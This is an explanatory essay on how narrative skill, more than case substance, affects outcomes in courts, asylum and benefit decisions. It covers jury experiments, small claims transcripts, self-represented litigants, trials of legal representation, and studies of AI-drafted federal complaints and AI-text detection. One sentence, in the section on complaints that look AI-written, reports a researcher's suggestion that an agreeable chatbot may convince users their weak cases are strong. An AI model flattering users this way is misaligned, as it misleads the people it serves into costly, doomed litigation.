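# Storytelling skill and fairness in AI advice and adjudication

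## What does it mean for a decision to follow the telling and not the case?

A decision follows the telling and not the case when two people whose cases have the same substance get different results because one of them gave the better account. The substance of a case is the facts, evidence and rules that ought to determine the outcome. Courts, asylum authorities and benefit offices decide many cases partly on what people tell them, as when a tenant explains why a landlord owes her money or a refugee explains why he fled. Narrative skill is the ability to give an account that is ordered, complete, relevant and well worded. People differ widely in this skill, mostly for reasons (schooling, language, health, practice) that have no bearing on whether they are in the right.

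Most of the older evidence comes from three human settings. In civil courts, many people appear as self-represented litigants, meaning without a lawyer (the term is "pro se" in the US and "litigants in person" in England). In asylum systems, an official or judge decides whether to believe the applicant's account, a step called credibility assessment. In welfare and employment offices, caseworkers deal with applicants directly and have some freedom to decide whom to help and how much. The same problem arises with two kinds of AI tool. Advisers help a person understand or write up a case, while decision tools sort, score or decide cases for an institution. Many recent tools use a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to predict which words come next, which allows it to process or produce an account.

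### Delivery, structure and content

*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) divides a bank customer's complaint into delivery, content and structure. Priest decided in advance which of these ought to affect the remedy. Delivery is the complaint's vocabulary, grammar, formality and politeness, and Priest classed it as irrelevant. Content is what the complaint says, such as the evidence it cites, the harm and the alleged error, and Priest held that it ought to count. Structure is how the complaint is organised, including its coherence and chronology. Priest classed structure as relevant to procedure only, presumably because an orderly complaint is easier to process but doesn't make the bank any more at fault.

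Structure doesn't fit neatly into this set. In the 1980s the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie split the evidence from a real murder trial into 119 short statements and varied the order in which mock jurors read them. According to OnFiction's *Juries and Stories* (2011), 78% of jurors voted guilty when the prosecution's evidence followed the order of its story and the defence's evidence came witness by witness. When the arrangement was reversed, 31% voted guilty. Hastie's *What's the story?* (2008) explains that the two researchers had expected this because jurors find it easier to build a story when the evidence arrives in the order of the original events.

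Ordering alone produced a 47-point swing, which is very large. The figure comes from mock jurors reading one case, so we shouldn't expect the same number in a housing court. But the result makes it hard to treat structure as harmless.

The theory behind the experiment also helps explain why gaps make an account so much less convincing. Hastie and Pennington argue in *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior* that jurors build a causal story from the evidence rather than weighing each item separately. Jurors trust the story according to how much of the evidence it covers, how complete, consistent and plausible it is, and whether a rival story would do as well. They give too little weight to the credibility of the sources and the strength of each inference. Hastie and Pennington suspected that judges are open to the same influence, but they had watched only four judges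 work through two of the test trials, and those judges spent more time on credibility than the jurors did.

### Two ways to lose

Telling a story poorly can hurt a person's case in two ways. The missing-fact effect is the part of a difference in outcome caused by the weaker teller leaving out or burying facts that matter. The style effect is the part that remains when the facts given are the same and only the wording differs.

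Suppose a landlord keeps a tenant's deposit and blames her for a burn on the kitchen worktop. The burn was there when she moved in, and she has a dated inventory, signed by both of them, that records it. Now imagine that she could put the same claim before a large number of deciders in three versions:

- Polished and complete: "The burn predates my tenancy, as item 14 of our signed inventory of 3 March confirms."
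- Plain and complete: "That burn was already there. Its on the list we both signed 3 March, number 14."
- Plain, with the inventory left out: "That burn was already there and he knows it."

| Version of the claim | Claims won (invented numbers) |
|---|---|
| Polished and complete | 70% |
| Plain and complete | 66% |
| Plain, dated inventory left out | 30% |

The best and worst versions are 40 points apart. Changing the wording from polished to plain while keeping the inventory accounts for 4 of those points, which is the style effect. Leaving out the inventory accounts for the other 36, which is the missing-fact effect. An observer who saw only the top and bottom rows might well conclude that the deciders strongly favored polished prose, when nine tenths of the gap arose because they were never told about the inventory.

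The split depends on a version that isn't in the table, one with polished wording but no inventory. If that version won 34% of the time, good wording would add 4 points with or without the document. If it won 50%, good wording would add 4 points for a tenant who had produced her proof and 20 points for one who hadn't. Something like the second result seems quite possible, since a reader with no document has little to judge by except the prose. A style effect measured on well-documented claims may therefore understate the effect on poorly documented ones.

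A decider can also miss a fact that is on the page. If the tenant mentions the inventory once, in her ninth paragraph, between the broken boiler and the landlord's brother, and the decider never takes it in, she has lost because of a missing fact, just as if she had forgotten to mention it.

The two effects are worth separating because they need different solutions. When the tenant loses because nobody learned of the inventory, someone should have asked her whether she had a signed list. Asking takes little effort and does not require a wiser decider. When she loses because of her spelling, further questions won't help, and she needs a reader who is less influenced by wording. Each solution does almost nothing for the other problem. For example, a decider who was completely indifferent to grammar would still reject the third version of the claim.

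The U.S. Supreme Court considered a version of this problem in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). New York City let welfare recipients contest the end of their payments in writing or through a caseworker, but not by speaking to the official who made the final decision. The majority held that this was not enough, because the right to be heard had to suit the capacities of the people heard. Most recipients, it reasoned, lacked the education "to write effectively", and a letter gave them no chance to adjust their argument to the points that seemed to trouble the official. Where a recipient's truthfulness was in question, the majority thought writing a "wholly unsatisfactory basis for decision".

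Six years later the same court declined to extend that right to disability benefits. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which the Social Security Administration reproduces among its rulings, the justices held that the existing procedure fully answered the objections from *Goldberg*. The agency sent recipients a detailed questionnaire that set out which information was relevant, and it invited them to get help from a local office in filling it in. This is a very clear legal precedent for using better questions to obtain missing facts. But the court put more weight on the fact that the decisive information usually came from doctors, who can write well, so the same procedure may not work when claimants have to supply the story themselves.

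### When a good story deserves to win

A decider should still consider how well an account hangs together. Griffin (2013), in *Narrative, Truth, and Trial*, describes a theory of proof by Michael Pardo and Ronald Allen, on which a fact-finder asks which of the available explanations would, if true, best account for the evidence as a whole. On that theory, a fact-finder should look for coherence. If the tenant's dates contradict each other, the landlord's version should become more credible. The US Supreme Court endorsed something similar in *Old Chief v. United States* (1997), where it described evidence as having force "beyond any linear scheme of reasoning".

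Griffin accepts that stories are unavoidable at trial but worries that a familiar story can override doubts that are better supported by the evidence. Griffin's example is Mark Jensen, whom a Wisconsin jury convicted in 2008 of poisoning his wife Julie. She had left a neighbour a letter naming her husband as the "first suspect" if anything happened to her. The defence argued that she had killed herself and written the letter to frame him. The letter is arguably consistent with both accounts, yet one juror called it a "clear road map" to conviction. Coherence is some evidence of truth, but people can build a coherent story around an ambiguous fact, and some are much better at it than others.

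Detail has a similar standing, and studies have measured how well it separates lies from truths. *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (Verschuere and colleagues, 2023) reports nine studies in which people judged honest and deceptive statements. Those who used their intuition freely did no better than chance, while those who judged only by how detailed a statement was could consistently tell lies from truths. The margins were modest, however. *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"* gives accuracy from detail alone as about 59% in one of the studies and 66% in another. If true and false statements are equally common and the errors fall evenly on both, a detailed statement is about twice as likely to be true as false at 66% accuracy, and about 1.4 times as likely at 59%.

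Odds like those are useful, but they fall far short of settling a claim. Honest people who narrate badly also give few details, so a decider who treats a lack of detail as a sign of lying will most often wrongly suspect the people who are already worst at telling their cases. Asking for more detail before drawing the inference would remove some of the error.

A further argument rests on fairness rather than accuracy. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, point out that the right to a hearing is empty unless the decider can change their mind. A judge who never yields to a good argument is a bad judge, but so is one who sides with whichever advocate is most convincing. They call the range between these extremes persuadability, meaning how far a decision depends on who argues the case, and they measured it in AI judges on legal questions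 that had divided appeal courts. Such questions may have no single right answer that a decider could find unaided, so the decider needs the arguments.

This seems right, and it narrows the complaint. A decider may properly respond to an argument that brings out a relevant fact or rule, or to a contradiction that casts doubt on one. The problem arises when the telling influences the decision beyond what it reveals about the case. In the deposit example, a decider who finds for the tenant after learning of the inventory is responding properly. The extra 4 points for elegant wording are harder to defend, because the plain version gave the same date, document and item number.

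### Why comparing winners with losers proves little

Among decided cases, the well-told ones probably won more often, but that alone would not show that the telling influenced the decisions. A strong case is easier to tell well, and a tenant who writes an orderly letter may also be more likely to keep an inventory. Better tellers may find lawyers more easily, and lawyers may prefer cases they expect to win. Each of these would produce a gap in win rates between good and bad tellers even if deciders were indifferent to style.

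Research on legal representation suggests how badly observational comparisons can mislead. The Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, a student-run law office, had more requests for help with unemployment-benefit appeals than it could accept, so Greiner and Pattanayak (2012), in *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*, randomly chose which of 207 claimants would be offered representation. Of those with an offer, 76% won, compared with 72% of those without one. The difference was not statistically significant, and its 95% interval ran from 6 points lower to 16 points higher for claimants with an offer. An observational study of the same kind of appeal in Boston, published in 2006, had reported gaps of 19 to 24 points between claimants with and without representation.

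The two figures don't measure quite the same thing. The randomised study tested an offer of help from one office, and some claimants without an offer found help elsewhere; the 2006 study covered only people who attended their hearings. Even so, Greiner and Pattanayak's diagnosis is persuasive. People who get lawyers differ from those who don't in effort, energy, articulateness and persistence. Case files rarely record these traits, so researchers usually can't adjust for them statistically.

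The bias can also run in either direction. About half of the studies of American juvenile courts that Greiner and Pattanayak reviewed associate having a lawyer with harsher outcomes. They doubt that the lawyers caused those outcomes and think it more likely that judges appoint lawyers for the children they already expect to lock up.

A matched comparison avoids this problem by holding the case fixed and varying the telling. Random assignment achieves this on average, by making two groups alike except in the help they receive. A matched-guise test achieves it directly, because researchers present the same content in different styles of speech or writing and compare the judgments. Priest used this design on AI systems that decide consumer complaints, and found that changes to relevant facts moved their decisions 49 to 387 times as far as changes of style did.

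A matched-guise test can't measure the missing-fact effect if every version of the tenant's claim includes the inventory. Any difference in outcome is then due to the style effect, provided the rewriting kept the facts the same. To measure the missing-fact effect, a researcher has to remove the inventory on purpose, as in the third version of the claim. Neither experiment shows how often real tenants forget to mention the inventory, which can be learned only from actual filings and hearings.

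## Do people without lawyers lose because they tell their case badly?

People without lawyers lose partly because they tell their case badly, but the raw figures probably exaggerate the problem. Levy's *Empirical Patterns of Pro Se Litigation in Federal District Courts* tallied the outcomes of US federal civil cases from 1998 to 2017, excluding the types of case brought mostly by prisoners. Among final judgments won by one side, plaintiffs won 51% when both sides had lawyers, but only 4% when they had no lawyer themselves. Defendants won 49% when both sides had lawyers and 14% when they had none.

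Poor storytelling can't explain all of these losses. Many plaintiffs' lawyers collect a fee only if they win, so they turn away weak cases, and some of the people they turn away sue anyway. Levy suspects that this matters most. Plaintiffs without lawyers also bring a different mix of cases. They brought 32% of civil rights suits but only 2% of product liability suits. Finding out how much storytelling matters requires listening to what these litigants say, then comparing different tellings of the same case.

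### What small claims litigants leave out

For *Litigant Satisfaction Versus Legal Adequacy in Small Claims Court Narratives* (1985), O'Barr, an anthropologist, and Conley, a former trial lawyer, taped 30 cases in Durham, North Carolina, and 25 in Denver, Colorado. The courts heard disputes over less than $1,000, and almost none of the litigants had a lawyer.

Small claims courts let people talk more freely than ordinary courts do. In an ordinary trial, a witness usually may not repeat what somebody else said, guess at motives or wander off the question. O'Barr and Conley had earlier studied an armed robbery trial in which a shop clerk, describing the getaway car, said "I was told seventy-three". The judge struck the answer. A moment later the clerk said "It was a seventy-three Pontiac", and that answer stood, although she knew no more than before. In all 55 small claims cases, the two researchers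 saw a magistrate exclude evidence only once.

Every litigant took the chance to tell a story. Most went through events in order, and many acted out conversations or held up exhibits. Some were plainly glad to have done it. One tenant, a law graduate behind on his rent, knew he had no defence to eviction. He still spent several minutes describing his troubles, and said that coming to court had at least made him feel better.

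A litigant can feel better after telling a story that the magistrate can't use. The accounts often lacked a theory of who was responsible. People said things like "The rent started falling behind" or "The tools got stolen". A court can't do much with that, because a plaintiff has to show that someone did something that caused the harm. O'Barr and Conley trace the habit to ordinary conversation, where the listener asks questions that help establish who was responsible. If a man says that his car blew up, his friend asks what he did to it, but a magistrate who listens silently doesn't ask that question.

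A woman whom O'Barr and Conley call Miss Harrell sued a garage owner over a rebuilt engine, for which a friend of hers had paid $312. The engine had leaked oil from the first week, she had since added more than $230 worth, and her transmission was failing. She had lost her job and then her apartment, and by the time of the trial she was sleeping in the car. Her account was vivid, but she never explained what the owner had promised her or how he had broken the promise. O'Barr and Conley remark that if she blamed anything, it was the engine. The owner ignored her troubles and talked about the bill of sale, which limited his liability. The magistrate accepted his version of the deal and awarded her the price of the engine, which the owner had apparently been willing to refund before the trial.

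A better account might not have won her more. If the limit on liability was valid, a lawyer might have won her the same refund. But nobody tested whether it was valid, because only the owner presented a legal theory.

Conley and O'Barr later built a book around this contrast, *Rules versus Relationships* (1990). Rule-oriented litigants, like the garage owner, talk about contracts, duties and breaches. Relational litigants, like Miss Harrell, talk about need, decency and how people have treated each other. Courts find rules much easier to act on. In the 1985 article, Conley and O'Barr had already asked whether the ability to give a legally adequate account varies by race, ethnicity or gender, which would make informal courts less fair than they look, but they had too little data to answer.

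A questioner can sometimes supply what the teller leaves out. A Durham man sued a dry cleaner and a clothes shop over a ruined suit. He brought the suit, the laundry ticket and the cleaner's lab report, and relied on them to make his case. The cleaner used the report to blame the fabric. The shop blamed the manufacturer, whom the man hadn't sued, and the magistrate told him to come back after the shop had tried to get a refund. O'Barr and Conley think he had a good warranty claim against the shop, whoever made the cloth. They think a lawyer would have added an argument about who was to blame and why, but no new facts.

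In Denver, movers scratched a man's brass bed and then stripped some of the finish while trying to repair it. The referee, who was a lawyer, asked him a few short questions, including when the move took place, whether he had hired the defendant, and when he handed the headboard back for repair. His answers established what lawyers call a bailment, in which a business that takes charge of someone's property for a fee must return it undamaged or pay. The man won compensation for the damage, though not the price of a new bed. When the referee later let him speak freely, he gave a much weaker argument, roughly that the movers had accepted responsibility by trying to help.

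Two trials are weak evidence that a handful of questions can help this much. The trials took place in different states, and most of the Durham magistrates were not lawyers, so the one who heard about the suit may have missed the warranty point. O'Barr and Conley wrote that they didn't have enough data to link narrative styles to results.

A missing legal theory is similar to a missing fact because a question or a sentence could supply it. The two aren't quite the same, though, since the magistrate could get the facts by inspecting the suit and reading the report.

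Questions don't always bring out a point that someone makes only in passing, either. In the Denver court, the parents of a teenage driver wanted to argue that they shouldn't be held responsible for a son who didn't obey them. The referee thought only the amount of damages was open to dispute. At one point the father did question the amount, suggesting that a friend of the plaintiff had "just typed up something" to charge her for a rental car, but he then went straight back to talking about his son. The referee let the matter drop and found for the plaintiff.

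### Hedges, hesitations and credibility

The way people speak may also hurt their case. In 1978 Erickson, Lind, Johnson and O'Barr ran a matched-guise experiment on what they called powerful and powerless speech. Powerless speech has many hedges ("sort of"), hesitations, intensifiers ("so very") and rising, question-like intonation. Mock jurors received the same evidence in one style or the other, and they tended to find the witness less credible when the style was powerless.

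Grieshofer's *The importance of being heard* cites this research for the claim that litigants who speak powerlessly win less often, which probably goes too far. O'Barr and Conley say the research is about how people evaluate testimony, and a witness can lose some credibility without losing the case. The witnesses in those trials also had lawyers to question them and sum up afterwards. Someone who has to be both witness and advocate might suffer more from a hesitant manner, though a magistrate who listens to nervous people all day might learn to ignore it.

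Hedges are also hard to class as pure style. A witness who says "I think it was about five" may be accurately reporting how well she remembers, and a decider should rely on her less than on someone who looked at a clock. Leaving out a qualifier can mislead, as in the example of the shop clerk and the Pontiac, where dropping "I was told" made a second-hand fact sound first-hand. If some of what researchers count as powerless speech does signal how well the speaker knows something, a decider isn't wrong to give it some weight.

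### Lay people and lawyers write up the same dispute

Much of the damage to an unrepresented person's case may happen before the hearing. Grieshofer observed 40 hearings in the small claims and family courts of England and Wales, where cuts to legal aid have left many more people without lawyers. The share of private family hearings with at least one unrepresented party rose from about 55% in 2012 to about 80% from 2015. In these cases the parties assemble most of their evidence before the hearing, through forms and written statements, and many family cases settle without a final hearing, so a fact that someone leaves off the form may never reach a judge.

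Governments have been building online courts for people to use without lawyers. Toy-Cronin, Irvine and colleagues (2018), in *Testing the Promise of Access to Justice through Online Courts*, pointed out that these courts rest on the untested assumption that lay people can explain a dispute clearly and accurately. Even Lord Justice Briggs, a leading advocate of online courts in England, thought that litigants in person "tend not to perform with distinction" when they have to write a claim on a blank sheet of paper.

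The New Zealand team planned a direct test. They invented a dispute between two family members over an unpaid loan and put together a bundle of text messages, emails and bank documents, along with a narrative account. Each participant would read the bundle and then interview a research assistant playing the unpaid lender, asking anything they liked. They would then file a claim on the lender's behalf through a mock portal modelled on the one British Columbia's online tribunal uses. Some participants were members of the local community, and the others were lawyers with at least three years' litigation experience.

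This is a good design because everybody has access to the same facts. If lay people leave something out of their claims, they either didn't ask about it or didn't see that it mattered.

*Tighten, Cull and Focus* (2022) reports that the lay claims were of lower quality overall than the lawyers'. Retired judges assessed a subset of the claims without knowing who had written them. Lay people were worse at reporting legally important details, and they were confused about corporate responsibility, which presumably means they weren't sure whether a company or a person was liable for the debt. When they included an important detail, they sometimes didn't make clear why it mattered, or worded it so unclearly that it confused the reader.

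O'Barr and Conley had heard much the same in Durham and Denver nearly four decades earlier. The New Zealand result is considerably better evidence of a difference in skill, because a lawyer's better claim there can't be due to a better case. Most of the faults are also examples of the missing-fact effect.

However, some lay people filed very good claims and some lawyers filed poor ones, including claims so complicated that they would have been uneconomic to pursue.

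These findings should be applied to real courts with caution, for two reasons. The lay participants wrote up somebody else's dispute, because people often get a friend or relative to help them. A helper is calmer than someone whose own cousin owes her money, but learns only what they think to ask about, so real litigants could do better or worse. The bigger limitation is that the judges gave opinions on the quality of the claims but didn't decide the dispute. A judge can often recognize a sound claim even when it is muddled, particularly if there are bank records, so we can't tell how many of the weaker claims would have lost.

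Writing probably matters most when a court looks at nothing else. In US federal courts, a defendant can ask the judge to dismiss a suit based on the complaint alone, before anyone produces evidence. *Biasing Access to Justice* (Quintanilla, Allen and Hirt, 2015) cites earlier research on employment discrimination suits in which plaintiffs without lawyers were about three times as likely to lose at that stage as those with lawyers. They were about twice as likely to lose at summary judgment, when the judge also considers the evidence. Bad drafting would produce this pattern, but so would lawyers refusing hopeless suits, which tend to fail early.

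### The same case, with and without a lawyer's name on it

Quintanilla and colleagues also ran their own experiment, which held the claimant's storytelling skill constant. In the case they used, an employer had passed over a computer programmer, Ms Smith, for a manager's job, possibly because of sex discrimination. Participants read a memo from the employer's law firm, then a memo from a judge's clerk and finally a summary of the trial. The researchers randomly told some participants that Ms Smith had a lawyer and others that she was representing herself, but kept the rest of the file virtually identical. At each stage, participants chose how much the employer should offer to settle, up to $75,000.

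The 39 employment lawyers in the sample offered her $13,450 less on average when she had no lawyer (95% interval $3,627 to $23,227). The 198 law students offered $4,709 less and the 157 members of the public offered $8,066 more, but neither difference was quite statistically significant. The lawyers' average offers at each stage were as follows.

| Stage | Ms Smith has a lawyer | Ms Smith has no lawyer |
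|---|---|---|
| Before she sues | $19,461 | $7,967 |
| Summary judgment | $35,705 | $15,660 |
| After the evidence at trial | $42,013 | $35,749 |

Quintanilla and colleagues think that lawyers pick up a bias against unrepresented people as they enter the profession. This may be right, but participants could also have made low offers because they expected the claimant to handle her case badly. At the first stage, the researchers asked them to imagine being a partner in the employer's law firm. Such a partner could fully respect Ms Smith and still expect her to miss a deadline or mishandle a motion, which would make her claim cheaper to settle. Some of the penalty would then come from the bad advocacy that participants expected, including bad storytelling.

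The gap narrows sharply once the trial evidence is in and she has little left to get wrong. But with only 39 lawyers, the change between stages could easily be due to chance. Under either explanation, she would receive less money for the same case, and writing a better letter might not help her much.

### What lawyers do besides tell the story

The sociologist Rebecca Sandefur pooled 12 studies of how people fare with and without lawyers. According to Quintanilla and colleagues, her 2010 analysis found that having a lawyer made a favourable result between 19% more likely and almost 14 times as likely, depending on how complex the setting was. In trial courts, people without lawyers were 6.5 times more likely to lose in fields of average complexity.

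These figures are presumably odds ratios, since people without lawyers can't be 6.5 times as likely to lose as lawyers' clients if those clients lose more than about 15% of the time. If people with lawyers won 60% of their cases, an odds ratio of 6.5 would mean that people without lawyers won about 19%, which is still a large difference.

Some of the difference could come from clients' own storytelling skill rather than from their lawyers, since articulate people may find lawyers more easily.

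In a later version of the analysis, published in 2015, Sandefur tried to work out which parts of a lawyer's expertise help clients. Knowledge of substantive law explained surprisingly little. Lawyers made the most difference by handling procedures that are simple for a lawyer, and in settings where their presence led courts to follow their own rules. For example, a judge might check whether a landlord served a valid notice if the tenant has a lawyer present, but accept the notice without checking if the tenant is alone, regardless of how the tenant describes events.

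Randomised trials remove the problem of lawyers choosing their clients, but the results conflict. Carroll Seron and colleagues published a trial in Manhattan's housing court in 2001. According to Quintanilla and colleagues, tenants with lawyers in that trial were more than four times as likely to keep their apartments. Greiner and Pattanayak's trial of unemployment appeals found almost no benefit from an offer of help. Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy then ran two trials on evictions in Massachusetts. In one, an offer of full representation made no clear difference. In the other, about two thirds of tenants who received the offer kept their homes, compared with about one third of those who did not.

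The settings probably explain much of this. Most of the unemployment claimants won even without an offer of help, so a lawyer had little to add. Tenants facing eviction have to get through a fast procedure, often against a landlord who has a lawyer.

In the eviction trial with the large effect, legal aid staff gave the comparison group instruction and help with their court forms, and those tenants still did about half as well. So the lawyers must have contributed more than a properly completed form. Some of that could have been better storytelling, in the courtroom or in negotiations with the landlord.

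Guidance for litigants without lawyers doesn't seem to have raised their win rates in federal district courts, which suggests that poor accounts aren't the main problem. By 2011, 87 of the 90 courts that answered a survey had introduced at least one measure to help people without lawyers, such as handbooks, standard forms, special software or clerks they could talk to about their cases. Most of the clerks' offices that responded considered tailored guidance one of the most effective measures. But Levy compared courts with and without various reforms and found no significant improvement in win rates. The Eastern District of New York overhauled its whole handling of such cases, and win rates there didn't improve relative to neighbouring districts.

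This is only moderate evidence against the idea that storytelling is the main problem. Publishing a 35-page handbook, as the federal court in Chicago does, is very different from getting a good account out of someone. Levy's win rates also leave out cases that settled, and a clearer complaint might have earned some plaintiffs a better offer. But the problems that district judges reported in the survey suggest why guidance on writing might achieve little. They mentioned incomprehensible pleadings, but also failures to respond to motions, find precedents and act on time, which could lose a case even if the litigant told her story well.

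### How much of the disadvantage is narrative skill?

Nobody has directly measured how much of the gap comes from narrative skill, so any percentage would be a guess, and it almost certainly varies by court. In federal court, most of the gap between 4% and 51% probably comes from which cases lawyers agree to take, and a good part of the rest from procedure. Narrative skill may well account for only a few percentage points.

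In small claims courts the share is probably much larger. The procedure is simple, few litigants have lawyers, and the magistrate may do little except listen. People like Miss Harrell are at a disadvantage against opponents like the garage owner, who know from experience what a court needs to hear. For people like her, leaving out the theory of the case could easily be the main avoidable reason for losing. The evidence is still a set of transcripts, with no count of how many results would have changed.

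Leaving out facts and theories probably harms people without lawyers more than clumsy wording does. O'Barr and Conley and the New Zealand team both found lay people omitting or obscuring things the decision-maker needed, while the evidence that style matters in court comes mainly from mock jurors' ratings of credibility. Few researchers have tested the effect of style on real judges, so it could be larger than it looks.

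A cleaner test would be to improve the accounts of a random half of litigants, give them no other help, and compare their results with those of the other half. The spread of AI-drafted complaints is a rough, unrandomised version of this test, because a chatbot can improve the writing without strengthening the case or removing the stigma of appearing without a lawyer.

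## Did self-represented litigants win more once AI wrote their filings?

Self-represented litigants in US federal courts don't seem to win a larger share of their cases now that many use AI to draft their filings. But they are filing far more cases, so the number who get a settlement has risen.

OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, and within three years a person with no legal training could turn a rambling account into a fluent complaint at almost no cost. If self-represented litigants had been losing many cases because of clumsy writing, their results should have improved as chatbots spread.

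### More cases, similar results

*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) tracked more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those filed by prisoners. The share of cases with a party who had no lawyer was roughly 11% for about two decades, but reached 16.8% by fiscal year 2025. Nearly all the growth came from plaintiffs, and most of it was in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where drafting the complaint is a large part of the work. Patent cases barely changed.

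Outcomes are harder to compare over time. Recent cases that have already ended did so quickly, often by dismissal, so a simple count would make recent litigants look unsuccessful. Shah and Levy therefore counted only cases that ended within 180 days, and left out any filed too recently to have had 180 days.

| How self-represented cases ended | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Judge dismissed the case | about 60% | 63% |
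| Settlement | about 20% | 23% |
| Self-represented party lost | 19% | 13% |
| Self-represented party won | under 1% | under 1% |

The drop in losses may come from a change in who lacks a lawyer. Shah and Levy's yearly counts imply that the defendant was the only party without a lawyer in about 19% of self-represented cases from 2015 to 2022, and in 9% by 2025. Defendants without lawyers usually lose, so if the outcome figures include them, as they appear to, the loss rate would fall even if nobody had written a better complaint. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, a critique of the study, argues that the drop deserves more attention.

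AI could also have helped some litigants without changing the overall percentages much. Suppose it drafted a third of self-represented complaints and raised the settlement rate for those by 9 points. The overall rate would rise by only 3 points, which is what Shah and Levy found. They had also expected easier drafting to attract weaker cases. If it did, AI may have helped individual litigants while the average case got worse, leaving the overall rates about the same. The data neither show that this happened nor rule it out.

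The raw number of settlements within 180 days rose from roughly 390 a quarter before AI to over 900 by the second quarter of 2025, while dismissals by judges rose from about 1,200 to over 2,500. Some of those settlements were probably for token amounts, but many people seem to have got something from going to court, which they might otherwise never have done.

### Complaints that look AI-written

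*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) compares complaints that look AI-written with complaints that don't. The study covers about 2.8 million federal filings, in which the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 11.33% before ChatGPT to 16.94% after. Cohen-Sasson then examined the text of 12,842 complaints by these plaintiffs, from civil rights cases and a broad group of other cases under federal statutes.

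Court records don't show who used a chatbot, so Cohen-Sasson scored each complaint on features common in AI prose and flagged those with a high enough combined score. The features were sentences of similar length, a varied vocabulary, and words that chatbots overuse. Some complaints from before ChatGPT existed also scored that high, so the useful figure is the increase in flagged complaints over that baseline.

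The increase was 13.9 percentage points among complaints that people drafted freely, but only 4.3 points among those on standard court forms. Cohen-Sasson uses the forms as a partial control. A form supplies much of the wording and leaves less room to paste in a chatbot's draft, so a real AI signal should be weaker there, as it was. But the printed wording would also dilute any other change in how people write, so the comparison gives only modest support to the idea that the flag picks up AI.

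Among freely drafted complaints filed after ChatGPT's release, the flagged ones cited more law and did worse.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.01 | 4.40 |
| Judge dismissed the case | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Case ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Plaintiff won, among clear judgments | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The win rates are very weak evidence because only 47 flagged cases ended in a clear judgment for one side. Three of those were wins (6.4%), and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 17%. The dismissal gap is based on 406 flagged and 1,911 unflagged cases and is unlikely to be due to chance.

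Part of the gap may come from timing, so it doesn't show that AI drafting gets cases dismissed. Cohen-Sasson compared all the cases that had ended, regardless of filing date. The flags became much more common as ChatGPT use grew, so the flagged cases are newer on average, and those that have already ended are disproportionately the quick ones. Shah and Levy use a 180-day window to remove this bias. Cohen-Sasson warns that many recent cases are still pending but doesn't apply a similar correction, so the gap could shrink considerably once those cases end.

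About 79% of flagged complaints also came from plaintiffs who hadn't appeared in the sample before, compared with 70% of the rest. First-time litigants may miss deadlines whoever drafted the complaint. People whose cases several lawyers have turned down may also be especially likely to ask a chatbot. Cohen-Sasson suggests that easier drafting lets people file weaker cases, and that a chatbot that tends to agree with its user may persuade them that those cases are strong. The data can't separate these explanations from a harmful effect of the drafting itself.

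### Can anyone tell which filings AI wrote?

Shah and Levy ran 1,600 complaints, 200 from each year from 2019 to 2026, through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. It flagged 1% of the complaints from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. The sample included complaints by lawyers, who are over-represented in the archive it came from, so 18% is not an estimate of AI use among people without lawyers.

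The Georgetown critique, which wrongly describes the whole sample as self-represented, calls this method suspect. Pangram is proprietary, and the benchmark that Shah and Levy cite for its accuracy didn't test legal writing. The critique also cites research in which detectors wrongly flagged text by people writing in a second language, and a study in which paraphrasing cut the detection rate from 70.3% to 4.6%.

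In Shah and Levy's paper, Pangram flagged only one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, when almost nobody could have used a chatbot, so false alarms can't explain a rise to 18%. But most of those complaints probably came from lawyers, so they are weaker evidence that Pangram rarely flags lay people's own writing, particularly when their English is limited.

Missing AI text seems the more likely error overall. In *SnapJudge* (2026), a study of AI-written mathematics, a recent version of Pangram caught only about a third of the proofs when given text extracted from a PDF. Complaints are much closer to ordinary prose than proofs are, but their specialist wording could still lead a detector to miss some.

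The critique also attributes the surge in filings to rising household debt, which it argues leads to more lawsuits against people who can't afford a lawyer. This explanation fits the figures poorly, because the number of cases in which only the defendant lacked a lawyer fell. The critique also blames a retreat by federal enforcement agencies, which is more plausible because it would leave more people to sue on their own behalf. If that retreat changed the mix of cases, comparing results before and after ChatGPT would be even less informative.

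Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes a Stanford study of four state courts in which one AI detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints from Santa Clara County, California, depending on its settings. The researchers therefore calibrated their tools on documents in which judges had caught fake citations, a near-certain sign that AI had helped write the filings, and compared these with filings from before ChatGPT. With this calibration, the share of Santa Clara complaints showing signs of AI drafting rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026.

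AI use rose much more among people without lawyers. Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026) reports signs of AI in 19% of self-represented litigants' Santa Clara complaints in 2024 and 72% in 2026, compared with about a third of lawyers' complaints.

If lay people in federal court use AI at anything like that rate, many of Cohen-Sasson's unflagged complaints from 2025 were partly written by AI. The flagged complaints would then come from the people whose AI use was most obvious, perhaps because they pasted in a draft without checking it. They might do worse than careful users for reasons that have little to do with the prose.

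High usage would also allow a better test. With 72% of lay complaints showing signs of AI, a real benefit should be visible in a court's overall results, without sorting the complaints by AI use. The Stanford study was designed to measure how common AI drafting is, not whether it helps, so someone still needs to run this test.

### Easier to read, but perhaps no easier to win

The Executive Brief's *AI is supercharging self-filed lawsuits, and courts are scrambling* reports that a US judge named Braswell has seen better-drafted pleadings and can often follow an argument more easily when AI has helped write it. *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026) says that she and many other judges find such cases easier to rule on.

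These remarks are compatible with the flat win rates. Clear writing makes a complaint easier to grant or to reject. If a plaintiff has sued in the wrong court, good drafting may help the judge see it sooner, which could explain some of the early endings in Cohen-Sasson's figures. Federal judges must also read lay filings generously and often overlook technical defects. Tidier prose helps less where they already do this well.

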